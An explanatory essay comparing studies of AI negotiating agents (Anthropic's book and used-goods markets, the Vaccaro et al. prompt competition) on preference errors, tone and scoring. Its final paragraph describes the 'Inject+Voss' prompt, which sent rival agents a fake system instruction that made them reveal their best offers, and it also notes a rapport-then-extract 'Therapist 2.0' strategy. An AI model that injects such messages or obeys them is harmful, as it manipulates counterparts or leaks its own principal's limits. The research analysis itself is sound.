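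One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The snowboard matched his taste exactly, but he didn't need a second one, and more skilful haggling would not have made the purchase useful.

To tell such mistakes from poor bargaining, researchers need a measure of what the person wanted that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) collected one. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agent and its person preferred the same book in 61% of the pairs drawn from those ten.

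Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent typically got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be fair, but the agent still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

An invented example shows how an agent's mistakes about preferences and its mistakes in bargaining add up. Suppose a reader would rate a novel 9 out of 10, a history book 6 and a cookbook 2, and her agent could get any of them by trading well. The agent wrongly thinks she would like the history book most. Even if it trades perfectly, she ends up with a 6 instead of a 9, losing 3 points because the agent misunderstood her. If it also bargains badly and gets the cookbook, she loses another 4. A better negotiator would recover only those 4 points.

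In the real book market, Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the shortfall came mostly from what they didn't know about their participants. An agent that faithfully followed a mistaken ranking would seem to ignore its participant's wishes. A test of whether agents follow payoffs should therefore compare an agent's trades with the ranking it had, and separately compare that ranking with the participant's own.

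The used-goods market allows only part of this separation. Sellers named a minimum price in their interviews, but the agents often had to guess how much their owners would value a purchase. Without knowing that value, nobody can calculate the surplus from the purchase, and a high price might reflect either weak bargaining or a good guess about how much the owner wanted the item.

Owners rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, giving Opus's 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic points out that people with weaker agents might never learn that they were losing money.

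When a person doesn't state their preferences, the model uses its own default. In a shopping test with no bargaining, Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three Claude models the same 20 coffees, 50 times each, and asked only for "coffee beans". Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 runs, and its output described this as the safest choice without stated preferences. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. An agent that brings such a default into a negotiation may bargain hard for something its owner doesn't care about.

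The book market also provided a better test of instructions. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This time the experimenters set the instructions, so the owners' personalities can't explain the result. The finding still depends on which models and instructions they compared. If two models were similar in strength but had opposite instructions, the instructions might well matter more.

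### A competition between written strategies

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) used a single model, GPT-4o mini, and varied the prompts, which were written by 253 people. The contestants practised with a negotiation over a used lamp, saw how their prompts did in another over a used table, and then submitted a final version. Agents using the final prompts negotiated with one another in three new scenarios, over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

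GPT-4.5 read each prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertive and competitive tactics. The researchers then fitted

outcome = b0 + b1·warmth + b2·dominance + error.

In the 2025 analysis, warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents in every kind of negotiation, and in the rental and job cases they also earned more points overall. But they earned fewer points in the deals they completed, so their overall advantage came from having fewer negotiations break down. Dominant agents earned more per deal, though the two sides' combined points were somewhat lower. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

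The results of two prompts show the extremes. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to act as a therapist whose main goal was rapport, and then use what it learned from listening to extract as much value as possible. That agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

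The contestants chose how warm to be, so the apparent effect of warmth may come from other differences between the agents. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal, which suggests that they also made more generous offers, and counterparts may have agreed because of those offers rather than the kind words. In the supply-contract experiment, the most capable models reached agreement every time even without messages. To isolate tone, an experimenter could keep the ruthless agent's offers, rewrite only the messages around them, and see whether counterparts still left. A counterpart that rejected a profitable price because the message was rude would be giving up profit to punish the sender.

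### Whether the findings conflict

Instructions made no detectable difference when agents traded used goods, but they made a large difference in the competition. The two settings differed in almost every factor that could affect how much instructions matter.

| | Used-goods market | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | a short interview, sometimes with a sentence or two on tactics | full strategies, tested and revised for prizes |
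| Models | Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini only |
| Other side | many possible partners | one partner at a time |
| Measures of success | sales, prices and owners' ratings | points claimed, combined value, the counterpart's impression and speed |

Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully in pilot tests than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. That choice made instructions more likely to affect how the agents bargained. Because every agent ran the same model, the competition also couldn't show how much the model matters.

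The overall winner, NegoMate, used a prompt that told its agent to analyse its role, weigh each issue, set a walk-away point and compare strategies before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for combined value and the 93rd for the value it won for itself. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason before answering unless a prompt tells it to, so NegoMate's prompt may have added a step that many newer models take without being told. The prompt would probably help those models less.

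Ruthless agents did so badly partly because of how they were scored. Each agent's ranking depended in part on the impression it left on its counterpart, which friendliness was almost certain to improve. The prompt that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", would have ranked first on price alone, but it was in the bottom 4% for impressions, which lowered its overall ranking.

The number of partners matters too. In the competition, an agent couldn't make up for a failed negotiation by finding another partner, whereas a seller in the used-goods market could. Suppose that a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a ruthless one closes 55% and earns 60. If each can keep trying until it closes a deal or runs out of partners, and delay doesn't reduce the payoff, their average earnings are as follows.

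| Partners available | Warm agent | Ruthless agent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 33 |
| Two | 48 | 48 |
| Three | 50 | 55 |

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies more widely. A seller loses less from a failed negotiation when another buyer is waiting, so the same prompt to bargain ruthlessly can do badly in a tournament but well in a marketplace. An agent that responds to payoffs should bargain harder as the number of available partners rises, but neither study tested this by varying that number.

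The results for completed deals are easier to reconcile. Dominant agents got better terms in the competition, and aggressive sellers got slightly better prices in the used-goods trades, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero with 69 people. A direct test would offer the same item for sale many times and independently randomize the model, the asking price and the tone of the instructions, much like the crossed design for labels and payoffs.

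### Counterparts with the same training

In the two marketplaces, copies of Claude dealt with other copies of Claude, and in the competition GPT-4o mini dealt with itself. Agents that share a habit can reach agreement easily. Both sides of the bicycle sale expected to split the difference, and they agreed on a price in a few messages. The outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the buyer had refused to move from $55.

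Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with some of their prompted agents in 1,550 negotiations and rate the experience. These ratings correlated at 0.54 with those given by other agents, so people tend to find an agent pleasant if GPT-4o mini rates it as pleasant. That supports the finding about warmth and impressions, but it doesn't show that warm agents would get more deals or better prices from people.

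"Inject+Voss" is the clearest case of a strategy whose success depends on the counterpart. The agent using it sent the other agent a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. GPT-4o mini often complied, so the first agent knew how far it would go and met any worse offer by asking how it was supposed to accept that. A person who received this message would have little reason to answer honestly, and a model trained to ignore such tricks might not answer at all.
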